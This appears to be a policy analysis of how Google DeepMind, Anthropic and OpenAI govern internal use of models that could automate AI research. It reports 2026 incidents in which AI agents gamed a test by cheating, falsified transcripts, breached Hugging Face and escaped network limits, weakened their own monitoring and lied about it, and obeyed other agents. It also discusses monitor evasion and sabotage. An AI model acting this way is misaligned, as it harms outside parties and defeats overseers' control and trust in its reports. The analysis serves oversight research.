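Google also publishes assessments of individual models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers machine-learning research as one of four risk domains and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The report dates from November 2025, five months before Google added the stealth and situational awareness level to its framework, so it provides little information about how newer models compare with the current thresholds.

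### Who makes the decision?

Each company's own employees decide whether its model has crossed the threshold, and the company would bear the burden if it has. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, including its conclusions about thresholds. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on changes to the policy.

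The conflict of interest is sharper at the Critical level than at High. If OpenAI rated a model High in self-improvement, it would need security controls that it already needs for models rated High in biology or cyber capability, so the rating would add little burden. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so a great deal of money could depend on whether a speed-up was fivefold or only fourfold, or whether it had lasted long enough.

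Companies also have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, because customers and investors like to hear that a model can do research. A developer may therefore want to describe the same system as a breakthrough in an announcement and as below the threshold in a safety document. Outsiders can easily check for this by comparing the two.

Outside evaluators have so far had little to do with this threshold, though they could do more. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had tested. The Astra card also mentions no external evaluator in its account of the self-improvement tests, although Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking skills. OpenAI has a practical excuse for not having outsiders run the debugging test, which uses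 confidential experiments, but less of an excuse for the test that involves training a small model on a single chip.

Anthropic requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the research-automation threshold and the company has removed too much from the public version for readers to assess it properly. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, this rule doesn't require the review that might have corrected the mistake. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review whatever the company concludes, which helps. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, and some would presumably object to a conclusion that didn't match what they saw at work.

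The forum post proposes taking the decision away from the company. OpenAI would have to halt when an independent body found that a model's METR time horizon had passed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Testers could measure it before staff used the model, which would solve the circularity, and they wouldn't have to guess how much progress there would have been without AI. But the time horizon measures ability at tasks instead of the speed of research, so the two-month line would be partly arbitrary.

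The larger obstacle is that nobody can yet measure how well models do tasks that take two months of full-time work, which is more than 300 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers would need many new tasks of the longer length, and people to do them for comparison, before an outside measurement could replace the developers' own records.

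## What the threshold requires before and during internal use

Once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's research-automation levels, the company must approve any high-risk internal use before it begins. Anthropic's current policy relies more on explanations that it can publish after staff have started using a model. Google DeepMind's rule is stricter as written, but Anthropic shows outsiders more of its reasoning, and METR has found weaknesses in that reasoning.

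### Google DeepMind's approval process

For a model that edits the code Google DeepMind uses to train its next model, the company starts by developing safeguards. It doesn't specify these in advance, because it can't always predict what future models will need. It might let this model work only on a copy of the code, have a second model read every change, and ask an engineer to approve each one.

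The company then tests the safeguards and assesses the residual risk for both internal and external use. Testers could tell the model to slip faults into the code. Suppose, with invented figures, that it tries 200 times, the second model catches 190 of the faults, and the engineers catch another five, so that five, or 2.5%, get through. The risk also depends on how often the model would sabotage code without being told to. If it makes 10,000 changes a day and sabotages one in 100,000, a fault gets through about once every 400 days, or about once every 40 days if it sabotages one in 10,000.

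Google DeepMind says it may consider how effective the safeguards are and how prone the model is to misbehave. The model's tendency to misbehave is much harder to measure, because a misaligned model may behave well when its input looks like a test. The company may also consider how likely the model is to improve after the assessment, and whether a person or the model itself could switch off the safeguards.

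For misuse levels, the list of factors also includes what other companies' public models can do, but the list for research automation reasonably leaves this out. If a competitor already sells an equally capable hacking model with weak safeguards, holding back Google's model protects few people. But a competitor's automated researcher has no access to Google's training code, so it doesn't make Google's own automated researcher any safer to use.

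A model at a research-automation level also needs a safety case. In the example, the developer would have to justify the estimate of one sabotaged change in 100,000 and explain why one undetected fault every 400 days is tolerable, perhaps because later tests would expose it. Google DeepMind doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation.

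High-risk internal use may begin only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. This is the most valuable part of the procedure, because a model can't damage a safety study before it is approved for use. Its weakness is that Google DeepMind doesn't identify the body that decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who approve a deployment are independent of the people who want it.

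After deployment, Google DeepMind may update its assessment, safety case and safeguards in response to incidents and other monitoring. Any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance function. The company calls this "post-market monitoring", a term that suits products better than staff tools. It sets no fixed dates for reviewing the safety case. It checks new versions for important gains in capability, but ties its rule about repeating the full assessment to external deployment. If staff got a better version every month, it's unclear when the original approval would expire.

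### What counts as high-risk?

Google DeepMind defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to employees for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

The definition depends on what employees do with the model, but they can easily switch from one use to another. An employee with access to a model for summarising meetings could paste in training code and ask for improvements, unless the company had set up the tool to prevent it.

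The line between helping with research and automating it is also hard to draw. A model is helping when it writes one function for an engineer and automating research when it runs experiments for a week. But if a thousand engineers each handed over small tasks, the model could end up doing most of the company's research without any single request looking dangerous. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models built into its workflows. The company should therefore judge the deployment as a whole, which its definition allows because it refers to releases and use cases rather than individual requests.

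The company is also largely free to interpret "potential" and "severe", and it doesn't promise to publish its classifications. It aims to inform governments when a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk, it can approve a high-risk internal deployment without telling anyone outside the company.

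### Why research models get stronger weight security

Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach its misuse thresholds, Level 3 for those that can accelerate research and Level 4 for those that can fully automate it. The levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and higher levels protect a model's weights from more capable attackers. Level 3 may include measures that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

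The main reason for the difference is that a thief could use a stolen research model to build other dangerous models. Stealing a model with weapons knowledge gives the thief that knowledge, but a thief with an automated researcher and enough chips might develop better weapons knowledge, better hacking skills and a stronger successor. Google DeepMind thinks this could happen quickly at the automation level and could be catastrophic without an effective defence.

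At the misuse levels, the company sees less reason to accept the drawbacks of stronger security. It expects the biological threshold to matter most for people with low or medium resources, who are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves. For cyberattacks, it relies on automated defences. The acceleration level falls in between because a thief who took only the weights would not get the tools and workflows that helped speed up research. That argument is weaker if the stolen model can help the thief rebuild them.

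These levels are recommendations. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it judges that security adequate, for example because comparable models have the same level of protection. If every developer relied on that comparison, they could all keep the same weak security.

Weight security also guards against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. It does little about a misaligned model that stays inside and does its assigned work badly, so Google DeepMind also needs the approval process.

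### Two models at Google DeepMind

Suppose Google DeepMind wants 5,000 engineers to use two new models. One greatly helps with cyberattacks and reaches only the cyber level. The other has sped up AI research enough to reach the acceleration level, but no other level.

| Before wide use by staff | Hacking model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Level 2+, or a finding that existing security is adequate | Level 3, or a finding that existing security is adequate |
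| Tested safeguards and a residual risk assessment | No duty | Yes, for high-risk use |
| Safety case | No duty | Yes, for high-risk use |
| Approval by the governance function | No duty | Yes, for high-risk use |

The company could give all 5,000 engineers the hacking model once it had secured the weights and applied its baseline controls, such as background checks. It could do much the same with the research model if the engineers used it only to summarise meetings, but it would need tested safeguards, a safety case and approval before they used it to design and run AI experiments.

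The engineers might use the hacking model to rebuild the company's security systems. Google DeepMind gives this as an example of high-risk internal deployment, but it wouldn't trigger a review here, because the duty applies only to models at a research-automation level or the lower stealth level. A real model with such strong hacking skills might well reach the stealth level too, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

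The research model raises a different problem because staff must already have used it, since it reaches the acceleration level only by speeding up research. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether staff must stop using the model while the company writes the safety case. If high-risk deployments may take place only after approval, that seems to mean they must. A pause would be a serious loss for a company whose research had just become much faster, so it should start writing the safety case when the model reaches an alert threshold. The framework allows early safeguards of this kind "where appropriate", but doesn't always require them.

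### Anthropic's affirmative case

The closest thing to this approval process in Anthropic's earlier policy was the affirmative case about misaligned goals. Anthropic had to make this case once a model reached AI R&D-4, the level for automating entry-level research. Under the May 2025 version, the company had to present evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the reasoning that connected them.

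In the training-code example, Anthropic would have had to address the model's chances of sabotaging the code and the measures that would catch the sabotage. An engineer who deliberately used the model to sabotage the code would have fallen outside the affirmative case, which covered only a model's misaligned goals.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it wasn't required to write an affirmative case for that model, but it was already writing similar documents voluntarily.

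#### The 2025 trial run

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written in 2025, covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It presents the work as practice for obligations that the company might later face under its policy. According to the commentary *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the report was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

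The report considered nine routes to a later catastrophe, several of them inside the company. For example, the model might do safety research badly on purpose, leave hidden weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to exploit, or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that all nine were unlikely because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing such tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

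METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had seen the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic review of it, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of the METR review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues in the draft.

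METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about hidden reasoning. Anthropic's argument relied on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might follow a simple misaligned aim almost by instinct, without writing down anything a monitor could detect. METR considered this unlikely, and not very dangerous in a model as limited as Opus 4. The objection would be more serious for a model that could do a researcher's job, because two of the three reasons in Anthropic's argument depended on what Opus 4 couldn't do.

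#### The report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a similar report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it the following month and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

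METR added that it would have been less confident if customers hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company that must decide before internal use can't have that evidence. So METR's agreement is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that such a report would be good enough to approve a new model for internal use.

### Misuse protection at AI R&D-4

Some critics pointed out in 2025 that AI R&D-4 would require a case about misalignment but no new protection against misuse, and the policy's text supports their claim. For its main weapons threshold, Anthropic required both the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse. For AI R&D-4, it required only the security standard and the affirmative case on misalignment. Deployment standards covered employees as well as customers,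 so the omission affected internal use too.

By then, Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 protections to its most capable models. If one of them had reached AI R&D-4, the company would have had to write a new document. It would have had to add safeguards only if it couldn't make a good enough case without them.

In practice, the model would probably have had some protection against misuse. A model that could replace a junior researcher might well be capable enough in biology to cross the weapons threshold, which would trigger the deployment standard. But the critics were right that safeguards against helping with weapons wouldn't necessarily stop an employee from directing a thousand automated researchers to train an unsafe model in secret.

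Anthropic's current plans for the research-automation threshold do address it. The company intends to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by employees or models. This would work well in the secret-training example, because training a model takes a lot of computing power and should leave traces. However, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

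Anthropic has not waited to reach the threshold before expanding its monitoring. In August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended its offline monitoring, which looks for problems after the fact, to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic replaced the affirmative case with Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. For each model a report covers, the company describes its tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether the internal deployment decisions it made between reports still seem reasonable.

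Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model could significantly increase the risks from misalignment or automated research, without waiting for the next full report. This duty applies whether or not the model has reached the research-automation threshold.

The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier, not when staff begin using it. If staff began on 1 June and the decision took three weeks, the analysis could appear as late as 22 July, after more than seven weeks of use. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't require the company to finish a Risk Report first. Google DeepMind, by contrast, must complete its safety case before high-risk use of a model at a research-automation level.

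Crossing the threshold still adds to Anthropic's duties. It can make an outside review compulsory, and it triggers two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, though only while the lead lasts. If all competitors with models past the threshold have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. But several companies could easily reach the threshold at about the same time, at least one of them without strong safety measures, and then neither promise would require Anthropic to delay. It could still choose to.

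#### A model that never went on sale

The August 2026 Risk Report shows the advantage of not tying reports to the threshold. It covered Model 2, an internal system that *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

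Anthropic judged that its models were still below the research-automation threshold. According to a story carried by Webull, the company found that AI had significantly sped up its AI research, but didn't yet believe it had doubled its speed. It was less confident than before because models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests. If Risk Reports had been required only above the threshold, the company could have used Model 2 without having to publish anything about it.

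#### When the published argument falls short

In February, Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people often judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

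With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model had automated research in a key field. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

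Publication at least let METR find these mistakes and recommend a larger survey and earlier warning signs. Google DeepMind could make similar mistakes in an internal safety case without outsiders knowing. But Anthropic's policy doesn't let reviewers block a deployment either, so staff can keep using a model even after a reviewer finds the company's argument inadequate.

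## Internal risks that the threshold leaves without a duty

Google DeepMind has to review staff use of a model only if the model has reached a research-automation level or the lower stealth level, the company is deploying it rather than developing it, and the use is high-risk. A danger inside the company can fail any one of these conditions, in which case no review is required. Even if a danger meets all three, the review can miss it if it comes from the people who run the company and not from the model.

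| Why the danger escapes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong capability | A skilled hacking model that can't automate research attacks another company while doing an honest employee's task |
| Wrong stage | A model breaks out of its computing environment during training or a test |
| Too early | A model that is below every threshold, or that nobody has fully tested, switches off a monitoring tool |
| Wrong actor | An executive uses obedient automated researchers to gain power in secret |

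Events in 2026 provided real examples of everything in the table except the executive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. About a week later they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

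The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found.

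The message counts are fairly reliable because they come from the board itself, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain. The investigators studied about a week of activity, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards.

Hacking ability would not have triggered a duty like Google DeepMind's, because it counts only towards a misuse threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability but not for self-improvement, and Greenblatt (2026) estimates that this model accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's account of the incident gives no rating for the research model, but the company had not announced that any model had reached High in self-improvement.

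The stealth level might well have applied. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others worked out how to falsify their own transcripts, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A company could hardly rule out that a model that behaved this way would undermine human control.

But Google DeepMind excludes further development from the review at both the stealth level and the research-automation levels, and running a hacking test on a model is part of developing it. The company would not have had to do a review even if the model could have automated all of AI research. A lower threshold or a better choice of capability would have made no difference unless the duty had also covered tests.

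Google DeepMind would need approval before an outside organisation ran the same hacking test on such a model. Because of the exclusion, it would not need approval to run the test itself, even though it might do so with fewer safeguards and closer to its own important systems.

### Skill and willingness

Hacking skill explains how far the agents got, but OpenAI blames their attempts on four kinds of behaviour: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A model can do all of these without being able to automate research, and most of them with little hacking skill.

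Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes two milder cases that OpenAI discovered in May 2026. One model, asked a routine question about earnings in a California county, used an exposed access key without permission and made up the figures. Another uploaded a file to the internet just so it could cite the file as a source. Neither case seems to have required much technical skill. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met a cyber threshold, and the research model probably would have too, but a weaker model that oversteps its permissions in small ways could easily fall below it. That may be acceptable for catastrophic risk, since a model that can't hack well usually can't do much damage by hacking.

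Willingness is also hard to measure because it depends on the setting. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during this kind of hacking test. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This matters for the stealth level, where Google DeepMind can accept a model without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. Suppose a company finds that one agent in 10,000 misbehaves in its product. Without the product's protections, the rate could be one in 100, which would mean 300 misbehaving agents in a test of 30,000 instead of three.

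Even that calculation wrongly treats the agents as independent. A single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. An estimate that multiplies the number of agents by a small chance of misbehaviour would badly underestimate an event like this. But some agents read the board, reasoned that the attack was unethical and left.

### Training and testing

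On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training tried to identify who wrote a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a chatbot on the live internet, though nobody had asked it to test the limits of its environment. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report, the model got its first outside answer at 09:50, and the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alarm at 10:02. A person acknowledged the alarm at 10:05, but the model kept running until 12:34.

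OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm was false. Under that rule, the model should have stopped about two hours earlier. The monitoring worked well, but the company was slow to act on it. A review before the training run might have exposed that weakness if it had covered who could stop the run and how quickly.

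Anthropic has had similar trouble with tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems. Hacking ability clearly mattered here too, but Anthropic judged in August that its models were below its research-automation threshold. A duty tied to that threshold would therefore not have applied at any stage.

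The duty leaves out development for a good reason. A company can't write a safety case until it has trained and tested the model to find out what it can do, so requiring a safety case before any testing would prevent it from ever starting.

That argument justifies exempting the first tests from a full safety case, but not from every duty. A company usually knows a good deal about a new model before testing it, because it knows what the last one could do. If the last model was good at hacking, the company could assume that its successor is at least as good until tests show otherwise. Even without knowing the new model's exact abilities, it could then require monitoring, a check on what the test environment connects to, and a named person with the power to stop the run.

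### Below the threshold, or before the assessment

If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's levels, the company considers the model's risk acceptable for both development and deployment because the model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. This assumes that harm depends mostly on capability, but access can matter as much.

In October 2026, OpenAI agents doing coding work for staff twice weakened the systems that monitor them, and one falsely denied doing so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, whose debugging test score the month before was below OpenAI's indicative level for High self-improvement. The agents needed permission to edit software that included the monitoring, but they didn't need the ability to automate research.

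These two cases come from ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for development doesn't apply. Google DeepMind's duty might have covered them through the stealth level, if the company had judged that the model had reached that level and that this coding work was high-risk. Both judgments are uncertain. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the stealth level the most important of the new lower levels to get right, but says its definition is vague and it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

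A model may also be above a threshold without anyone knowing. Google DeepMind ties its full assessment to a model's first external deployment, so a model it never releases has no deadline for that assessment. The most active model in the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's Model 2 were both for internal use only. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may assess such models anyway.

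A company can also act when no threshold requires it to. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after noticing problems with its behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who took this as a hopeful sign, because the company had taken down a popular system for more testing even though that slowed its own work. Thezvi replied that it was bad news for this to count as good news. Both reactions are reasonable, since OpenAI accepted the slowdown without a research-automation threshold requiring it, but acted only after staff had started using the model.

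| Incident in 2026 | What mattered most | Stage | Would a duty like Google DeepMind's have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hacking, persistence and cooperation between agents | Testing | No |
| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed in July | Hacking | Testing | No |
| Contact with an outside chatbot, September | Persistence and getting round network limits | Training | No |
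| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI, October | Access to the monitoring software | Staff use | Possibly, through the stealth level |

Neither company had announced that any of these models had reached a research-automation threshold. The four incidents are a small sample, and a biased one because companies notice a break-in at another firm more easily than a subtly spoiled safety study. They are good evidence that serious misbehaviour can occur before a model reaches the threshold, but a poor basis for estimating how often research sabotage occurs.

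### METR's case for earlier duties

METR described much of this problem 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with ordinary products such as cars. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them. An unsold car endangers almost nobody, but an AI model can harm the public before its release. METR thinks AI is more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

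METR named three dangers that testing a model before release does little to address: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and the model pursuing its own aims during training or internal use. It added that stopping the use of a model ends the risks of using it, but someone could still steal the weights, so it considers training harder to reverse than internal use or release.

Google DeepMind has since answered part of this criticism by recommending stronger security against theft and reviewing high-risk internal use once a model reaches the relevant levels. It and METR still disagree about models with other dangerous abilities. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, with no exception for weapons. Google DeepMind instead relies on its baseline controls, which address biological risks better than hacking risks.

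METR's proposal for earlier tests would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the attack happened during a test. Earlier testing might have made it happen sooner. METR's other proposals are more relevant to this case. It asked developers to forecast what their next models would be able to do, avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle, and improve monitoring of agents inside the company.

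METR has since begun testing the companies as well as the models. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining they were an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to run AI there without authorisation. This kind of exercise tests access and oversight directly, and a company can run it on whatever model its staff are using, whether or not that model has reached a threshold.

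The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and outsiders to investigate the worst ones or at least check the company's findings. Logging would help with the weakest part of any threshold, the guess about what models below it won't do.

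### Insiders who want power

A few people at an AI company could use its models to gain power that nobody could check. A research-automation threshold is reasonably well timed for this risk, because automated researchers would give those people their advantage. But the review mostly covers the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, which monitoring, audits and alignment training guard against. An executive who wanted to seize power would want an obedient model, and an obedient model would do well in the review. Google DeepMind's list of safeguards for these models does include measures against large-scale misuse, but the executive might control those measures.

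Automated research also removes an informal check on powerful people, which is that they need help. If n employees know about a secret project and each has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose it takes 50 engineers to train a model that secretly favours one executive, and each has a 2% chance of reporting the plan. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If AI does most of the work and the executive needs only three engineers, that chance falls to about 6%. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores how real employees influence one another, but the chance would fall with any plausible figures.

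Models can act as a check by refusing to help, as some engineers would, but they can't yet do so dependably. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, then ran it when another agent, which had no authority over it, told it to. Other agents refused, and one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The argument from baseline controls is particularly weak here, because background checks and access restrictions protect a company from its junior staff much better than from its leaders, who decide who gets access. Stix and colleagues propose rules on who may use advanced internal models and for what, an oversight board with a support team, and reports to selected government agencies before internal deployment. The reports seem the most useful, because a board may find it hard to stop the people who appointed it, whereas reports give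 people outside the company the information. Officials could abuse that information too, so sending it to more than one agency would be safer.

The stronger whistleblower protection that METR requests also addresses this danger directly, and it requires no capability threshold. In the example with three engineers, raising each one's chance of reporting from 2% to 20% would raise the chance that at least one reports from 6% to 49%.

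No insider is known to have attempted this at any company, and none of the 2026 incidents resembles it. The case for a duty therefore rests on how bad and hard to reverse the outcome would be, rather than on evidence that it is likely. Anthropic's plan to log critical AI development comes closest to addressing the danger, though it would be more convincing if someone outside the company could also search the logs.

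### Do baseline controls fill the gaps?

Developers can reply that some protections apply even without a special duty. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safety and security measures as part of its normal development, before models reach its thresholds. On this account, a threshold only adds to existing measures.

OpenAI had baseline controls as well. Before the attack, it was monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. It had also tested the isolated environment where it ran the hacking tests. But it wasn't running its monitors on those tests, and it had left out the protections it gives customers.

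People also missed chances to step in. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team made repairs without understanding the cause. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 11 July, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

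This weakens the reply considerably. OpenAI had a tool that could probably have caught the problem and had used it elsewhere, but nothing obliged the company to use it where the risk was highest. A simple rule might have fixed that, such as requiring someone to confirm in writing which monitors cover a hacking test. Google DeepMind's baseline may be better than OpenAI's was, but the public can't check because the company hasn't published enough detail.

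How well the monitors would have worked is less certain than OpenAI suggests. When the company replayed the attack with its expanded monitoring system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and it had already used hindsight from the attack to improve its detection of such behaviour, which makes the same incident easier to catch. The September incident is better evidence because it was new and the alarm still came within minutes.

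### Is the harm serious enough?

Google DeepMind wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, and its Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm. By that standard, the incidents of 2026 were modest. The attack on Hugging Face didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and the agents took a limited amount of private information. A developer could argue that its safety framework exists to prevent catastrophes and that ordinary security rules can deal with break-ins.

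This reply is partly right, because an agent once uploading a file it shouldn't have doesn't justify demanding a safety case for every internal tool. But at Hugging Face, the agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters, and the harm was small largely because they used it to look for clues about a test. Agents with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done much more damage, so a company should judge the seriousness of an incident by the access its models gained as well as by what they did with it.

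Proportionality also counts in favour of cheap safeguards such as monitoring, which, unlike refusals, doesn't get in the way of a hacking test.

### Would a wider duty slow research too much?

If the monitoring overhead that Constantin reported applied to all of OpenAI's internal AI work, the company would lose about two months of work a year. On that figure alone, a company might do better to skip the monitoring and accept up to four two-week pauses a year like the one that followed the attack.

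The comparison is rough. It leaves out the staff OpenAI moved to security work and the longer delay to its largest planned training run, and monitoring only the riskiest tests would cost far less than monitoring everything. But it shows why a company's own interest in avoiding incidents may not be enough. Part of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and the comparison doesn't count that part. Economists call this an externality, a term METR used in 2025 to explain why internal use is a public concern.

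Monitoring is expensive, and a safety case before every experiment would be far more so. The incidents don't refute this argument from cost, but they do weaken the suggestion that developers can weigh that cost fairly by themselves.

### A security problem or a threshold problem?

Some people blame the attack on poor security, which a company should fix whatever its safety framework requires. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance and to missed warning signs. On this view, changing a capability threshold would be an odd way to respond to a security failure. Anthropic's breaches also fit this view, because they happened in misconfigured tests.

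Complete isolation would have stopped the attack regardless of the agents' goals, and a quicker response in May or early July might have stopped it too. A company doesn't need a theory of misaligned AI to conclude that it should investigate when agents it is testing get onto the internet.

But security flaws don't fully explain the incident. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the cheating had earned rewards, so the company was partly training its model to look for weaknesses. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and a more capable model will probably find more of them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

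A threshold can also show when a company's security is no longer good enough, though the reply treats the two as alternatives. An environment that safely contains a model that is mediocre at hacking may not contain an excellent one, so a company that tests hacking models needs to set a level of ability at which it must strengthen the environment. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does call for stronger security, but mainly to protect the weights. That wouldn't necessarily stop the model from attacking someone else, even if its weights remain secure.

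## Internal-use duties with other triggers

A developer can also tie duties on internal use to a model's hacking skill, its ability to evade oversight or its access to tools. Some laws tie these duties to the developer's size instead. All of these triggers can apply long before a model speeds up AI research, but most bring lighter duties than preparing a safety case.

### Hacking skill at OpenAI

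For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for security around the weights, misuse safeguards for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". For High biological capability, it calls for only weight security and the misuse safeguards, and for High self-improvement capability, only weight security.

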